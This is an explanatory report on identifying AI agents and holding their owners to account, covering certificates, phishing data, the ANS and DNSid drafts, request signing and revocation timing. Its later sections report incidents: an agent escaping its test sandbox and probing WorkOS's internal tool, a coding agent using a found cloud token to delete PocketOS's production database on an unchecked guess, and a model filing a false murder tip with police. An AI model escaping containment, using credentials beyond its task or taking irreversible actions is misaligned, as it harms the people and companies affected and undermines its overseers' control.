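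If the payment agent's company recorded example.com when it first signed a contract with the supplier, a simpler defence is to compare that name with the one the agent has been given. A program that compares names character by character will catch an extra word or swapped letter that a clerk may overlook. If the right name comes from a reliable source, the certificate is strong evidence that the agent has reached that domain.

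Even an exact match can mislead if the domain has changed hands. If the supplier lets example.com lapse, a stranger can register it and legitimately pass the CA's test. To guard against this, the ANS registration authority tests control again at every renewal and new version, and it must revoke the old registration if a different operator registers an agent at the same address. ANS also has a monitor that checks the registrar's record for a new registrant. These safeguards matter more for agents than for shops, because a scoring service that attaches reputation to the domain would otherwise credit the stranger with the supplier's good record.

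### How many phishing sites have certificates

The security company PhishLabs found encryption on 25% of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2017 and 49% a year later, as CircleID (2018) reported. PhishLabs later put the figure at 74%.

Phishing sites are now almost as likely as honest sites to have a certificate. Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026), in *PhiShark2026*, scanned pages that two threat feeds had reported as phishing between April and August 2026. They obtained certificate data for 95.4% of 33,387 phishing scans and 98.6% of 34,115 scans of ordinary sites. They counted every certificate they could collect, including any that would fail a browser's checks, so the share with valid certificates may be somewhat lower. Mitchell (2026), in *Phishing falls as attackers turn to AI & encryption*, reports that the security company Zscaler found that 95.2% of the phishing attempts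 it saw in 2025 came over encrypted connections.

The details of a certificate don't identify a phishing site either. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) compared phishing domains under Denmark's .dk ending with popular and little-visited ones. Two issuers that offer free certificates, Let's Encrypt and Google Trust Services, accounted for 87.4% of the phishing certificates, but Let's Encrypt alone had issued 87.6% of those on little-visited domains. Certificates lasted an average of 109 days for phishing domains and 108 for little-visited ones, compared with 179 for popular ones. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers had certificate data for only 270 of their 762 phishing domains, probably due to gaps in the search engine they used.

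Domain age separates the groups much better. Where Çolhak and colleagues knew a domain's creation date, 21.0% of phishing scans were of domains no more than a week old, while 91.5% of ordinary sites had domains older than five years. However, they drew the ordinary sites from a list of the ten million highest-ranked domains, which is bound to include few new businesses. A payment agent that refused young domains would avoid many frauds but would also turn away honest traders who had just started.

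About 45% of the phishing scans were of pages on free hosting services. The domain name of such a page usually belongs to the host, so the certificate shows that the host controls the name but shows nothing about the customer who wrote the page. The same would be true of a supplier that ran its invoicing agent at an address on someone else's platform. ANS would list the platform as the provider, and the supplier could add a signed statement authorising the platform to act for it.

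### Should CAs refuse certificates to bad sites?

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues certificates free of charge, had to answer this before it opened to the public. Aas (2015), in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*, argued that CAs should not police content. Aas ran the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, and made four main points:

- A CA sees little of what a site contains. Google and Microsoft crawl the web constantly and can judge far better.
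- Content changes faster than CAs issue and revoke certificates, and one bad page may sit on an otherwise honest site.
- Attackers can shop around, so what counts is the laxest CA, however careful the best one is.
- Almost every site now needs encryption. A CA that refused a certificate by mistake could push a lawful site off the web, which would amount to censorship.

Let's Encrypt nevertheless agreed to consult Google's list of dangerous sites before issuing certificates, because many people were uncomfortable with dropping such checks altogether. It stopped checking the list in January 2019.

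Critics replied that people took the browser's padlock as a sign of honesty, so a free certificate made a fake site more convincing. In 2017 Vincent Lynch of The SSL Store, a certificate seller, estimated from a sample of 1,000 domains that 96.7% of Let's Encrypt certificates containing "PayPal", or 14,766, had gone to phishing sites. Slashdot's *Over 14K 'Let's Encrypt' SSL Certificates Issued To PayPal Phishing Sites* adds that all other CAs together had issued 461 such certificates later used for phishing, and that some refused such names. Justin Jett of the network-analysis company Plixer wanted Let's Encrypt to vet applicants too, according to Slashdot's *Let's Encrypt Criticized Over Speedy HTTPS Certifications*.

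Lynch's figures show that phishers preferred a free CA that didn't screen names, but not that screening reduced fraud, since phishers turned away by one CA could use another. This supports Aas's point about the laxest CA, but that point would no longer hold if browser makers required every CA to screen names. The point about visibility would still hold, because when the owner of example-invoices.com requests a certificate, the site may be empty, and the name alone could belong to an honest bookkeeping firm.

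CA practice today is mostly what Aas wanted, but CAs still have some duties regarding risky requests and misuse. Under the version of the Baseline Requirements that took effect in June 2026, each CA must give extra scrutiny to "high risk" requests, which may include requests for names likely to attract phishers. But each CA sets its own criteria, and the scrutiny is meant to ensure that the ordinary checks were done properly. After issuance, anyone may report misuse. The CA must investigate within 24 hours and, if it obtains evidence that the certificate was misused, revoke it within five days. Certificates that last a week or less are exempt from mandatory revocation.

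Aas could leave phishing to others because browsers warn people about known bad sites. An agent that calls an address through an ordinary software library gets the certificate check but usually not the warning. The agent's operator could add a blocklist, but crawlers that look for fake login pages may find little to examine at an address where one program sends invoices to another.

### "A certificate proves only ownership, so agents need something else"

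From their objection that a certificate proves only ownership, Raskar and colleagues conclude in *Beyond DNS* that agents need signed proofs of capability, along with instant revocation. The step from certificates to capability proofs takes more premises than they state:

1. A web certificate shows only that its holder controls a domain.
2. Control of a domain reveals nothing about an agent's code or behaviour.
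3. A relying party has to know about an agent's code or behaviour before it deals with the agent.
4. Nothing else, such as a contract, a refund or a lawsuit, can make up for not knowing.
5. Signed proofs of capability would provide the knowledge.

The claim about what a certificate shows is correct for the common kind of certificate. Control of a domain reveals nothing about code, though a company that has traded under one name for twenty years has something to lose by cheating. Whether signed proofs would provide the missing knowledge depends on what anyone can establish about an agent's conduct, which is a large, separate question. The remaining claims, that this knowledge is needed and that nothing can substitute for it, both depend on who the other party is.

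The slogan is also ambiguous. It could mean that proof of domain control is useless for agents and designers should replace it, or, more weakly, that it is necessary but insufficient and designers should add to it. The title *Beyond DNS* suggests the stronger reading, but the paper's abstract describes a design meant to work "without abandoning existing web infrastructure". The layered design of Courtney and colleagues follows the weaker reading.

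Suppose a company's payment agent sends instructions to a well-known bank's agent. The company has the bank's domain from its account contract, so its agent can connect to that domain and check the certificate to confirm that it has reached a licensed institution with assets, a complaints department and a regulator. The check reveals nothing about the bank's model or system prompt, but for most payments the company doesn't need that information, because the bank will have to answer for its agent's errors. Proof of domain control therefore provides most of the assurance the company needs, except where money can't repair the harm, as with the emails that postmark-mcp copied.

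The bank example also shows why some proof of this kind is necessary. Suppose an auditor certifies that the bank's agent handles instructions correctly. The payment agent can't rely on the certificate unless it can tell that the agent now answering is the bank's. The same is true of any statement about an agent's conduct. The proof needn't involve a domain, however, because the auditor could name a cryptographic key instead, and the agent could prove that it held the key.

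An unknown trader's agent might offer spare parts at a good price from a domain registered last week. Its certificate is as valid as the bank's, but the payment agent has no earlier record to compare the name with, and the trader could abandon the name tomorrow and buy another for a few dollars. Proof of control is almost no evidence that the parts will arrive. It does let the payment agent recognise the same trader next time, so the company could start with a small order and place larger ones if the parts arrive. Buyers could also attach complaints or good reviews to the name.

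Proof of control is not enough for the trader, and sometimes it isn't necessary. If the trader's agent sells a puzzle solution that the payment agent can check before paying, the payment agent can buy it without identifying who found it. Identity matters when the buyer can't check the goods before paying, as with the spare parts.

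## Agents that make contact themselves, and who answers for them

When an unfamiliar payment agent places an order, the trader who sells spare parts also has to decide whether to deal with it. Before shipping on credit, the trader wants to know who runs the agent and whether anyone authorised the purchase. Web certificates normally don't help, because only the server presents one. A shop learns who a visitor is from a login form or a card number, if at all.

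An agent often calls other companies' services on behalf of someone who may not be watching. It may also pass tasks to helper agents, which make calls of their own.

### Four parties behind one call

Visitors to a website can usually treat the domain's registrant as responsible for the site. But suppose the manufacturer rents its payment agent from a software company.

| Party | In this case | Its part in a payment |
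|---|---|---|
| Operator | The software company | Writes the agent's instructions and can change or stop it |
| User | The manufacturer's finance manager | Gives the order and supplies the money |
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | Determines how well the model follows instructions |
| Host | A cloud company | Runs the machines and knows which customer rents them |

If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the manager may have given the wrong order, the software company may have written a bad instruction, the model may have misread a good one, or an intruder may have broken into the cloud company's machines. The agent's domain name identifies at most one of the parties that could be at fault. If the software company registered the agent under its own domain, the name identifies the software company, although the money belongs to the manufacturer.

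An ANS registration can name two of the four: the software company as provider, and the manufacturer by its Legal Entity Identifier. Their contract still determines who pays for a mistake.

### Client certificates and the private CA

One way to identify a caller is mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections, and in its mutual form the server asks the caller for a certificate too. Courtney and colleagues use it between registered agents:

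1. The payment agent opens a connection to the invoicing agent.
2. The invoicing agent sends its ordinary server certificate and asks for one in return.
3. The payment agent sends its identity certificate, which contains its full ANS name, and proves that it holds the matching key.
4. The invoicing agent checks the identity certificate against the ANS private CA.
5. The payment agent checks the invoicing agent's server certificate against the entry in the transparency log.

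After the fourth step, the invoicing agent can identify which version is calling, but the payment agent has only a hostname. The payment agent needs the log to find out which version the invoicing agent's operator has registered.

ANS already needed a private CA because public CAs may not put an ANS name in a web server's certificate. Browser makers have since added a second reason. Every certificate lists its permitted uses, and public CAs used to include both "server" and "client" in ordinary web certificates, so an operator could use one free certificate both for its website and to call other companies' services.

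Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) is ending the use of website certificates to identify clients. A CA signs website certificates with intermediate certificates, and any intermediate it discloses on or after 15 June 2026 must be for servers only. From 15 March 2027, the same rule applies to every new website certificate issued under a root on Chrome's list. CAs have acted before that deadline. Let's Encrypt's *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025), as revised, let the last users of its client option keep it until 8 July 2026. DigiCert has left out the client purpose by default since October 2025 and will remove it on 1 March 2027.

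Google's policy still allows client certificates. It exempts private CAs, and a public CA can issue them under a separate root that Chrome doesn't include. Google wants each root to serve one purpose. If payment terminals and browsers rely on the same root, for example, browser makers can't tighten the rules for websites without breaking terminals that nobody has updated. But as Ristić points out in *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication*, a root on Chrome's list can't serve another purpose anywhere, so the rule affects much more than browsers.

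The other root programmes are less strict, though none has set common rules for callers. In *Slightly off topic*, a March post to a CA/Browser Forum mailing list, Gamache (2026) asked what it would take to create such rules. He had confirmed with several CAs that he could get client certificates in nearly any organisation's name, because no rule governs the names in them. Adriano Santoni replied that each CA can legitimately do as it sees fit, and asked who would enforce a common standard. According to other replies, Apple accepts roots used only for client certificates and lets each CA propose its own requirements, subject to Apple's approval. Mozilla doesn't expressly forbid client-only certificates but maintains its list only for websites and secure email.

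Agents have lost less from the change in Chrome's rules than it might seem, because public client certificates were never as dependable as server certificates. Browser makers police server certificates for billions of visitors, but no browser is involved when the trader's server checks a caller, so the trader has to decide which CAs to trust.

A private CA can at least set strict rules for names. The one in ANS issues an identity certificate only after the registration authority has verified control of the domain. But if many registration authorities open, each with its own CA, the trader will have to install many root keys. The draft describes a planned shared registry that would distribute the roots of all compliant authorities.

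### Signing each request

Large websites often receive traffic through a proxy, a server run by another company that filters requests and passes them on. The caller's TLS connection ends at the proxy, so the website doesn't receive the caller's certificate directly. Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google, address this problem in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft of the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group. Their method avoids the problem by attaching a signature to each request.

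The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address. Each request includes that address, a signature, the signature's expiry time, and a list of what the signature covers. The trader's server fetches the keys without any earlier contact with the operator, checks the signature, and stores the keys for later requests. If the operator replaces a key, the address stays the same, so the trader can still recognise the caller.

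This clearly improves on how websites recognise automated visitors now. Many rely on the name a program sends, which anyone can copy, or on lists of network addresses, which a cloud company may rent to many customers.

The minimum signature, however, has to cover only the address of the keys and the name of the receiving site, not the page requested or the content sent. Suppose the payment agent orders 100 brake pads and signs only the minimum. A proxy that handled the order could change the quantity to 10,000 without invalidating the signature. Anyone with a copy of the request could also attach its signature to a different order to the same trader until the signature expired, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours.

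An operator can prevent changes to the order by including a hash of the content and signing that too. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests are for pages and have no content to protect. The trader should insist on a signed hash from agents that place orders or move money.

Even a complete signature shows only that somebody with a key published at that address signed the request. According to the draft, the signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad record can drop the address and set up another. The method is meant for honest callers that want websites to recognise them.

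### Carrying a user's authority

A client certificate or a signed request identifies the calling agent to the trader, but doesn't show that the manufacturer wants any brake pads. In the ANS draft, the user's permission is in a separate delegation token, which is signed by a service that the user has logged in to. The token might record that the finance manager allows this payment agent to spend up to $5,000 on spare parts before Friday.

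Keeping identity separate from permission lets the manager withdraw the permission without affecting the agent's certificate, and lets one agent work for many users with a different token for each. The trader has to check both, because a genuine agent may lack permission and a valid token may have been stolen.

This is harder when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose the payment agent asks a second company's agent to find the cheapest brake pads, and that agent asks a third to place the order. The trader sees only the third agent. To know that the manager agreed, the trader needs a chain of statements in which each agent passes on no more permission than it received. RFC 8693, the token standard that the ANS draft cites, lets a token list earlier agents in such a chain, but the recipient is supposed to base its decision only on the user and the agent now acting.

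A record of the chain would also help after a dispute. According to *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (draft, July 2026), no standard defines a portable record of which agent used whose credential, for what, when and through which intermediaries. Each company in the chain may have logs of its own part, but the manufacturer would have to persuade all of them to share.

The IETF has divided this work among several groups. In June 2026, its OAuth group, which maintains the main standard for granting programs limited access to an account, took on agents acting for users. A second group, WIMSE, covers how programs identify themselves across different systems. It has adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft that applies existing standards to agents. A third group, proposed in August, would deal with how software finds agents. Stable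 identifiers and most questions of trust are outside its scope, according to the ballot on its charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (IETF, 2026). With an agent index built only on that group's work, the payment agent could find out where to send a request, but not who was responsible for the agent that received it.

### DNSid: a record that names an owner

*DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) proposes a DNS record whose only purpose is to name the party that accepts responsibility for an agent. Ihsanullah wrote the draft at Identity Digital, which runs registries for domain endings. Identity Digital spun the work out as a company called Known in September 2026. The IETF had not adopted the draft by 2 December, according to CircleID's *Known Expands Advisory Council to Advance DNS-Based AI Agent Identity*.

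Under DNSid, each agent gets a domain name, and its owner publishes one text record beneath it. The record contains the owner's domain and links to two sets of public keys, the agent's current status and a log of its history. The owner signs the record with one key, and the agent signs its messages with another. Someone who steals the agent's key can pose as the agent but can't change the record, and the owner can still revoke the agent.

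The first entry in the log needs both signatures, so an owner can't claim someone else's agent, and a fraudster without a bank's key can't name that bank as the owner of a fake agent. The owner must also be a person or organisation that has registered a domain. An agent can't answer for another agent, so each helper the payment agent hires can be traced to a registrant if the helper has a DNSid record.

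The log is the most useful part for settling old disputes. In the draft's example, an agent signs a financial report, its owner shuts it down, and months later an auditor wants to know who was responsible. The DNS holds only current records, and by then the domain may have changed hands, but the log would still show which owner and key were valid when the agent signed the report. However, the owner chooses where to keep the log. If it disappears and nobody has a copy, the auditor can't verify the history.

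The draft deliberately leaves monitoring agents' behaviour and judging owners' honesty to other systems. It also has no procedure yet for transferring responsibility for an agent, so if the software company sold its payment agent to a competitor, the agent's record could not pass to the new owner with its history intact.

For hosted agents, the platform that registered the domain is the accountable owner and has to trace individual users through its own records. The trader then has one party to contact, but that party may have had no part in deciding to place an order. The record has no field for the model's developer.

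CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* points out that companies selling domains have a commercial interest in both ANS and DNSid. In the DNSid draft, Ihsanullah allows an owner to put all its agents under one existing domain but writes that the scheme's privacy and governance work best when each agent has its own registered domain. Separate domains would help keep outsiders from linking agents that the owner wants kept apart, but they would also multiply the yearly fees that registries collect.

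### From a domain to a person

A DNSid record shows other agents only the owner's domain, not a name and address. Ihsanullah presents this as a privacy protection. Finding the person or company behind the domain "may require registrar, registry, or legal process".

Whether that process succeeds depends on what the registrant told the registrar. Registrars have hidden most personal details from public lookups since 2018, when the European Union's data-protection law took effect. Some registrants also use a proxy service, whose name appears in place of theirs. The details can be false, too. ICANN's standard contract requires registrars to confirm that a registrant's email address or telephone number works, but this doesn't show that the registrant gave a real name.

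Hidden details are much less of a problem for DNSid than false ones, because DNSid is meant to identify an owner after something has gone wrong. If the details are correct but hidden, a court can order the registrar to disclose them after a fraud, although the trader can't use them beforehand to decide whether to accept an order. False details that are public may reassure the trader, and they won't lead the court to the owner.

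Hiding a registrant's details weakens the ANS monitor's check for a new registrant. If the registrar shows the same placeholder before and after a sale, the monitor may not detect the change.

An honest company can avoid the problem by publishing its legal name and having someone verify it. Registration data matters most when an owner does not want to be found, but that owner also has the strongest motive to give false details.

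### WorkOS: an intruder whose owner came forward

On 30 October 2026 WorkOS, a company that sells login and identity software, noticed many unauthorised requests to one of its internal tools. It published a notice on 2 November. Over the next three days a security researcher got in touch and accepted responsibility. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the researcher had been running security tests on an AI agent when the agent escaped from its isolated environment.

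WorkOS checked the researcher's claim by asking for details of the requests, their times, and traces the agent had left, which an outside forensics firm helped match to WorkOS's logs. This evidence was enough to confirm who owned the agent once somebody had claimed it. But as CircleID emphasises, WorkOS had not found the owner itself. The company might still not know who the owner was if the researcher had stayed silent.

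CircleID says ANS and DNSid are meant to fill this gap, but neither would necessarily have done so here. A researcher has little reason to register an agent that is supposed to stay inside a test environment. Even if the researcher had registered it, the agent could have sent its requests without a certificate or a signature, leaving WorkOS with no name to look up. Ihsanullah also warns that an agent without a record may still have an accountable owner.

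An index would have helped if something outside the agent's control had signed every request it sent. For instance, the researcher's network could have passed all outgoing traffic through a machine that added a signature. WorkOS could then have read the owner's address from its logs on 30 October. But this works only if the agent can't send traffic by another route, and this agent had already escaped from one environment. The signatures would also have to cover the details of each request. With only the minimum signature that Web Bot Auth requires, the researcher could reasonably have argued that somebody had copied it from a harmless request.

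Services could instead refuse every caller that doesn't identify itself. That would keep out agents with no credential, but an ordinary login requirement does the same without an index. The policy would suit public websites poorly, because it would also turn away people and simple programs that have no credential.

When an agent presents no identification, its host is a more promising lead than an index. Somebody owns or rents the machine it runs on, and a cloud company usually knows who pays the bill. A developer that provides the model through an API may also have records of the session. Network addresses can pass through several layers of resellers, though, and an agent that runs an open-weight model on its owner's computer leaves no records with either company. Where these records exist, they don't depend on the agent's cooperation, whereas an index entry is useful only if the agent can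 be connected to it.

### Agents whose operators have no domain

ANS and DNSid both assume that someone behind the agent controls a domain. Raskar, Sharaf and Chari (2026), in *Registry-Assisted Discovery for AI Agents and Workloads Without DNS Discovery Anchors*, describe operators for whom this doesn't hold, or doesn't help much:

- Moon Bakery owns a domain, but another company manages its website and the bakery can't easily publish agent records there. A listing service hosts the description of its ordering agent, and a cloud company runs the agent.
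- John has an email address, john@example.net, but his email provider controls the domain. His personal agent may run on a computer at home.
- A team at a programming event has a project account on some platform and needs an agent for a few days.

The NANDA project's draft would let such operators use a registry that links an identity, such as John's email address, to the description of his agent. The registry has to obtain evidence that John controls that particular mailbox. Proof that someone controls example.net isn't enough, because the email provider could then register agents in the names of all its customers. The bakery can place a file on its existing website as evidence. For the team, a check of the project account would be enough, and the entry can expire when the project ends.

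The July 2026 draft is more modest than NANDA's earlier plans. *Beyond DNS* proposed an index for agents in general, but under the new draft, software should skip the registry if it already knows where an organisation publishes its agents under its own domain. The draft also drops an earlier plan for directories to refer queries to one another. NANDA and the supporters of domain-based identity now largely agree about companies that can manage their own domains.

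Raskar and colleagues also say that software must not assume that whoever hosts an agent's description owns the agent. If Moon Bakery's agent takes an order and no cake arrives, the customer should complain to the bakery, even though the description is hosted on the listing service's domain and the agent runs on a cloud company's machines.

John is harder to hold responsible because a mailbox can be free, he can abandon it, and the email provider may not know his legal name. If he rented an agent from a platform instead, the platform would answer for it under DNSid. But the agent's name would belong to the platform, and he would lose it if he moved elsewhere. Supporters of domain names want to prevent this dependence. John could also buy a domain for a few dollars a year, if he were willing to maintain it.

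The registry helps other agents find John's agent, but it doesn't identify his agent when that agent contacts others. Web Bot Auth could identify it, and John wouldn't need his own domain because he can publish the agent's keys on a page at a hosting service. The spare-parts trader would then recognise the agent from one order to the next, but would probably ask for payment in advance on the first order.

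## Machine speed: spreading changes, withdrawing trust and settling disputes

The spare-parts trader may recognise a payment agent from one order to the next, but also needs to know if a thief copies the agent's key or the agent starts placing orders nobody wanted. On the web, such news can take days to reach everyone, which is usually tolerable for people who place a few orders a week. An agent can place one every second, so Raskar and colleagues want the NANDA index to withdraw trust in less than a second.

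### Four delays

Suppose the supplier's invoicing agent begins to send invoices with a fraudster's account number. Customers keep paying the fraudster until four things have happened:

- Detection: somebody notices that the account number is wrong.
- Decision: whoever can withdraw the agent's credentials confirms the report and chooses to act.
- Publication: the withdrawal appears in a list, a log or a DNS record.
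- Checking: each customer's payment agent consults that record instead of a copy it stored earlier.

Publication and checking together make up the spread. If the agent acts at a steady rate, then:

actions taken = rate × (detection + decision + spread)

Suppose the agent sends one false invoice a minute, and it takes two hours to notice, an hour to decide and an hour to spread the decision. The agent sends 240 false invoices in that time. An index that spread the decision instantly would prevent 60 of them. The formula counts actions but ignores the harm each one does, which matters a great deal in some cases.

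### How long each step takes now

Under the Baseline Requirements, a CA must revoke a certificate within 24 hours of getting proof that its key was stolen. For most other faults, as for misuse, the CA has five days. It must then update its public list of revoked certificates within another 24 hours. Browser makers collect these lists and send their own versions to browsers on their own schedules. Chrome's version contains a small selection of revocations, while Firefox's contains nearly all. Neither helps an agent much, because most software libraries that agents use to open connections don't check for revocation unless a programmer turns the check on.

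Disputes over who should hold a domain name take much longer. Under ICANN's standard procedure, the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), the holder has 20 days to respond. The panel normally has 14 days to decide, and the registrar then waits ten business days to give the loser time to go to court. Including the time to check the complaint and appoint a panel, a case takes about two months.

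| Mechanism | Time | Delay it affects |
|---|---|---|
| ANS monitor notices a changed DNS record | Under 24 hours (target) | Detection |
| CA revokes a certificate | 24 hours for a stolen key, up to 5 days for misuse | Decision |
| UDRP panel settles a dispute over a name | About 2 months | Decision |
| CA adds a revocation to its list | Up to 24 hours | Publication |
| ANS private CA publishes a revocation | Under 5 minutes (target) | Publication |
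| Browser maker updates its revocation list | No common deadline | Checking |
| Stored DNS answer, in the ANS draft's example | 1 hour | Checking |
| Stored index record, in NANDA's example | 1 hour | Checking |
| Web certificate expires | Up to 200 days, falling to 47 in March 2029 | Spread, if nobody checks for revocation |
| ANS registration expires, in the draft's example | 7 months | Spread, if nobody checks for revocation |

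The five-minute target in the draft by Courtney and colleagues covers only publishing the revocation, which the private CA must do in its list or through a service that answers queries about single certificates. The payment agent still has to check either source. If it checks only the expiry date, it could go on accepting a revoked identity for months.

Changes could spread faster through the transparency log. The draft aims to enter an event in under half a second in the typical case, and the event appears in the log once the operator signs an updated summary. A payment agent that looked up the invoicing agent's latest entry before every payment could learn of a revocation within seconds.

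But the draft also lets the payment agent skip this lookup. An operator may attach a receipt from the log to its agent's published description, and the payment agent can verify the receipt without contacting the log. The receipt proves that the registration entered the log, but it stays the same after a revocation, so a payment agent that relied on the receipt alone would not detect the revocation.

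A similar gap opens when the log is down. The payment agent then falls back to checking the certificate and the DNS, and records that it has done so. This lets transactions continue during an outage, but it also gives a thief with a stolen key a reason to block the payment agent's access to the log.

### Do DNS changes take two days?

*Upgrade or Switch*, by Raskar and colleagues, says that DNS changes can take 24 to 48 hours to spread in the worst case, which it calls unworkable for agents that change location often. Elsewhere the paper gives a worst case of about 24 hours and says that changes can reach large providers' resolvers in seconds. *Beyond DNS*, also by Raskar and colleagues, describes the DNS as having "minute-to-hour update cycles".

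The longest figure, 48 hours, has the weakest support. It comes from an article by DNS Made Easy, which sells DNS hosting, and is about the resolvers of consumer internet providers. The paper also cites a 2019 measurement study by Gao and Venkataramani, but that study covers the services that host DNS records for domain owners.

A change can take two days to spread if the supplier moves to a new DNS hosting company. The .com registry has long set a TTL of 172,800 seconds, or 48 hours, on the records that point to each domain's name servers, so some resolvers may keep querying the old company's servers for that long. If the supplier keeps its name servers and changes only the address of its invoicing agent, the supplier's own TTL applies. With the one-hour TTL in the ANS draft's example, a resolver that obeys the TTL has the new address within an hour, and after half an hour on average.

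The supplier can also cut the TTL to a minute the day before a move. Its customers' payment agents mostly run in data centres, where the operator can choose a resolver that respects short TTLs. An agent on a home computer is more likely to use one of the slow resolvers that the 48-hour figure applies to.

Very short TTLs prevent most of the caching that limits the load on DNS servers. Suppose that 1,000 resolvers constantly need the supplier's address. With a TTL of an hour, the supplier's name servers receive about one query every four seconds. With a TTL of one second, they receive 1,000 a second. Raskar and colleagues mention DNS Push, an existing standard that lets software subscribe to changes instead of asking repeatedly, as a way to deliver updates in under a second.

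An out-of-date address is also less dangerous than an out-of-date credential. If the cloud company has given the supplier's old address to another customer, the payment agent will reach a stranger's server, but the connection will fail because the stranger can't prove it has the supplier's key. The supplier loses some business, but nobody loses money to fraud. The exception is when the supplier moves because an intruder has taken over its old server and copied the key. Payment agents that still go to the old address will find a machine that passes the certificate check, so the supplier needs a quick revocation more than a quick DNS change.

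### Can a five-minute credential be revoked in a second?

*Beyond DNS* (Raskar et al.) states that credentials lasting less than five minutes "allow sub-second revocation". An issuer can withdraw trust by refusing to renew a short-lived credential, but one issued just before the refusal remains valid for almost five minutes. If agents renew at random times, their credentials take an average of two and a half minutes to expire, and only about one in 300 expires within the next second. An agent that acts once a second could take up to 300 more actions before its credential expires.

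To stop an agent within a second, the issuer has to tell relying parties that a credential is bad before it expires. The paper provides for this with status lists, which are long rows of ones and zeros with one digit for each credential. The issuer revokes a credential by changing its digit. If the payment agent fetched the list before every payment and the issuer updated it immediately, revocation could take under a second, even for a credential that lasted a year. The short lifetime doesn't make this revocation faster, but it limits the damage if the payment agent can't fetch the list.

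The paper lists sub-second revocation among the design's "concrete guarantees", but the rest of the design doesn't yet match that claim. The paper leaves the formal revocation protocols to future work. Its sample index record may be stored for an hour, and the certification in its sample AgentFacts runs from March 2025 to March 2026.

Renewal would also be a heavy load at the scale the authors expect. If a trillion agents each renew one credential every five minutes, issuers must produce

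10¹² ÷ 300 ≈ 3.3 billion credentials a second.

Agents would have to renew a little early to avoid gaps. If they renewed every four minutes, the load would be about 4.2 billion renewals a second.

Signing that many credentials is probably easier than making each renewal meaningful. One processor core can make tens of thousands of such signatures a second. At 30,000 a second per core, signing would occupy about 110,000 cores, spread across all the issuers in the world. But an issuer can't do a real check, such as a new audit, every five minutes. If it signs automatically without checking whether the agent still deserves the credential, the renewal shows only that nobody has yet asked the issuer to refuse.

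A million agents on the same schedule would need only about 3,300 renewals a second, which a large company could handle. The figure of a trillion agents is a forecast, and most of those agents may never interact with an unfamiliar party.

*Upgrade or Switch* (Raskar and colleagues) goes further and suggests proofs that expire in milliseconds. Light takes nearly 30 milliseconds to travel through a fibre from New York to London, so a ten-millisecond proof would expire on the way. The sender's and receiver's clocks might also differ by more than the proof's lifetime. The paper's comparison of options gives similar proofs a one-minute lifetime, which is more practical.

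### What a faster spread is worth

The value of a faster spread depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose an agent takes one harmful action a second and nobody notices for five days, about as long as WorkOS waited to learn whose agent had got into its internal tool. Suppose also that the decision is immediate. If the decision takes 24 hours to spread, the agent takes

1 × (432,000 + 86,400) = 518,400 actions.

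If the spread takes five minutes, the total is 432,300, so a spread nearly 300 times faster cuts the exposure by about 17%. If the spread still took 24 hours but somebody noticed the fault after one day instead of five, the total would be 172,800, a cut of two-thirds.

The table gives the totals for other spreads. It also shows what happens when a monitor notices the fault within a minute.

| Longest spread | Actions if noticed after 5 days | Actions if noticed after 1 minute |
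|---|---|---|
| 200 days | 17,712,000 | 17,280,060 |
| 7 days | 1,036,800 | 604,860 |
| 24 hours | 518,400 | 86,460 |
| 1 hour | 435,600 | 3,660 |
| 5 minutes | 432,300 | 360 |

When detection takes five days, almost all of the benefit comes from replacing a 200-day certificate with one that lasts a week or a day. Going from an hour to five minutes then saves less than 1%, compared with about 90% when detection takes a minute. An index with rapid revocation is therefore worthwhile mainly for faults that a machine can recognise at once, such as the use of a key that its owner has reported stolen. Slow decisions reduce the benefit just as slow detection does. If a CA spends a day investigating in the five-day example, the faster spread saves 14% instead of 17%.

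### PocketOS: nine seconds

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In 2026 an AI coding agent deleted its production database and the backups stored with it, as ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, it was doing routine work in a test environment when it encountered a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by itself, found a token for the company's cloud provider, Railway, and used it to delete a storage volume with a single request. The whole incident took nine seconds.

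Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the test environment. The token was genuine, and Railway's system carried out the request immediately without asking for confirmation.

No revocation scheme could have helped. A five-minute credential would still have had most of its life left. Even if PocketOS could have revoked the token in a tenth of a second, nobody had a reason to do so until the agent had sent the request, which was too late. The incident counts as only one harmful action in the formula, which makes it look trivial.

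The outcome depended on whether anyone could undo that action. Railway later recovered the data. It already gave customers 48 hours to undo deleting a volume through its website, but it didn't do the same for deletions made by programs. It has since extended the 48-hour window to all deletions. Crane wrote about the loss the next day, so with that window he would have noticed in time to reverse it himself.

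A delay of this kind gives people time to detect a problem and decide how to respond before the harm becomes permanent. A bank could similarly hold the first payment to a new account for a day. This would slow honest trade, which is one reason to hold only large or unusual payments. Holding payments does not stop leaks like the one through postmark-mcp.

Another protection limits the total an agent can do, however long it runs. If the finance manager's token allows the payment agent to spend $5,000 and a fault makes it pay out $10 every second, the agent reaches the limit after 500 seconds and stops. This limit takes effect more slowly than the revocation Raskar and colleagues want, but it works even if nobody is watching.

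### The false police tip: 72 days

In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site for tips about unsolved murders and filled in the form as someone who might know something about one of the cases, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

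Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and shut down the test. It told the police on 7 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) quotes the police department calling the delay "unacceptable". The department learned of the tip only when Anthropic got in touch. It then searched its records and found that the site had marked the tip as spam, so no investigator had received it.

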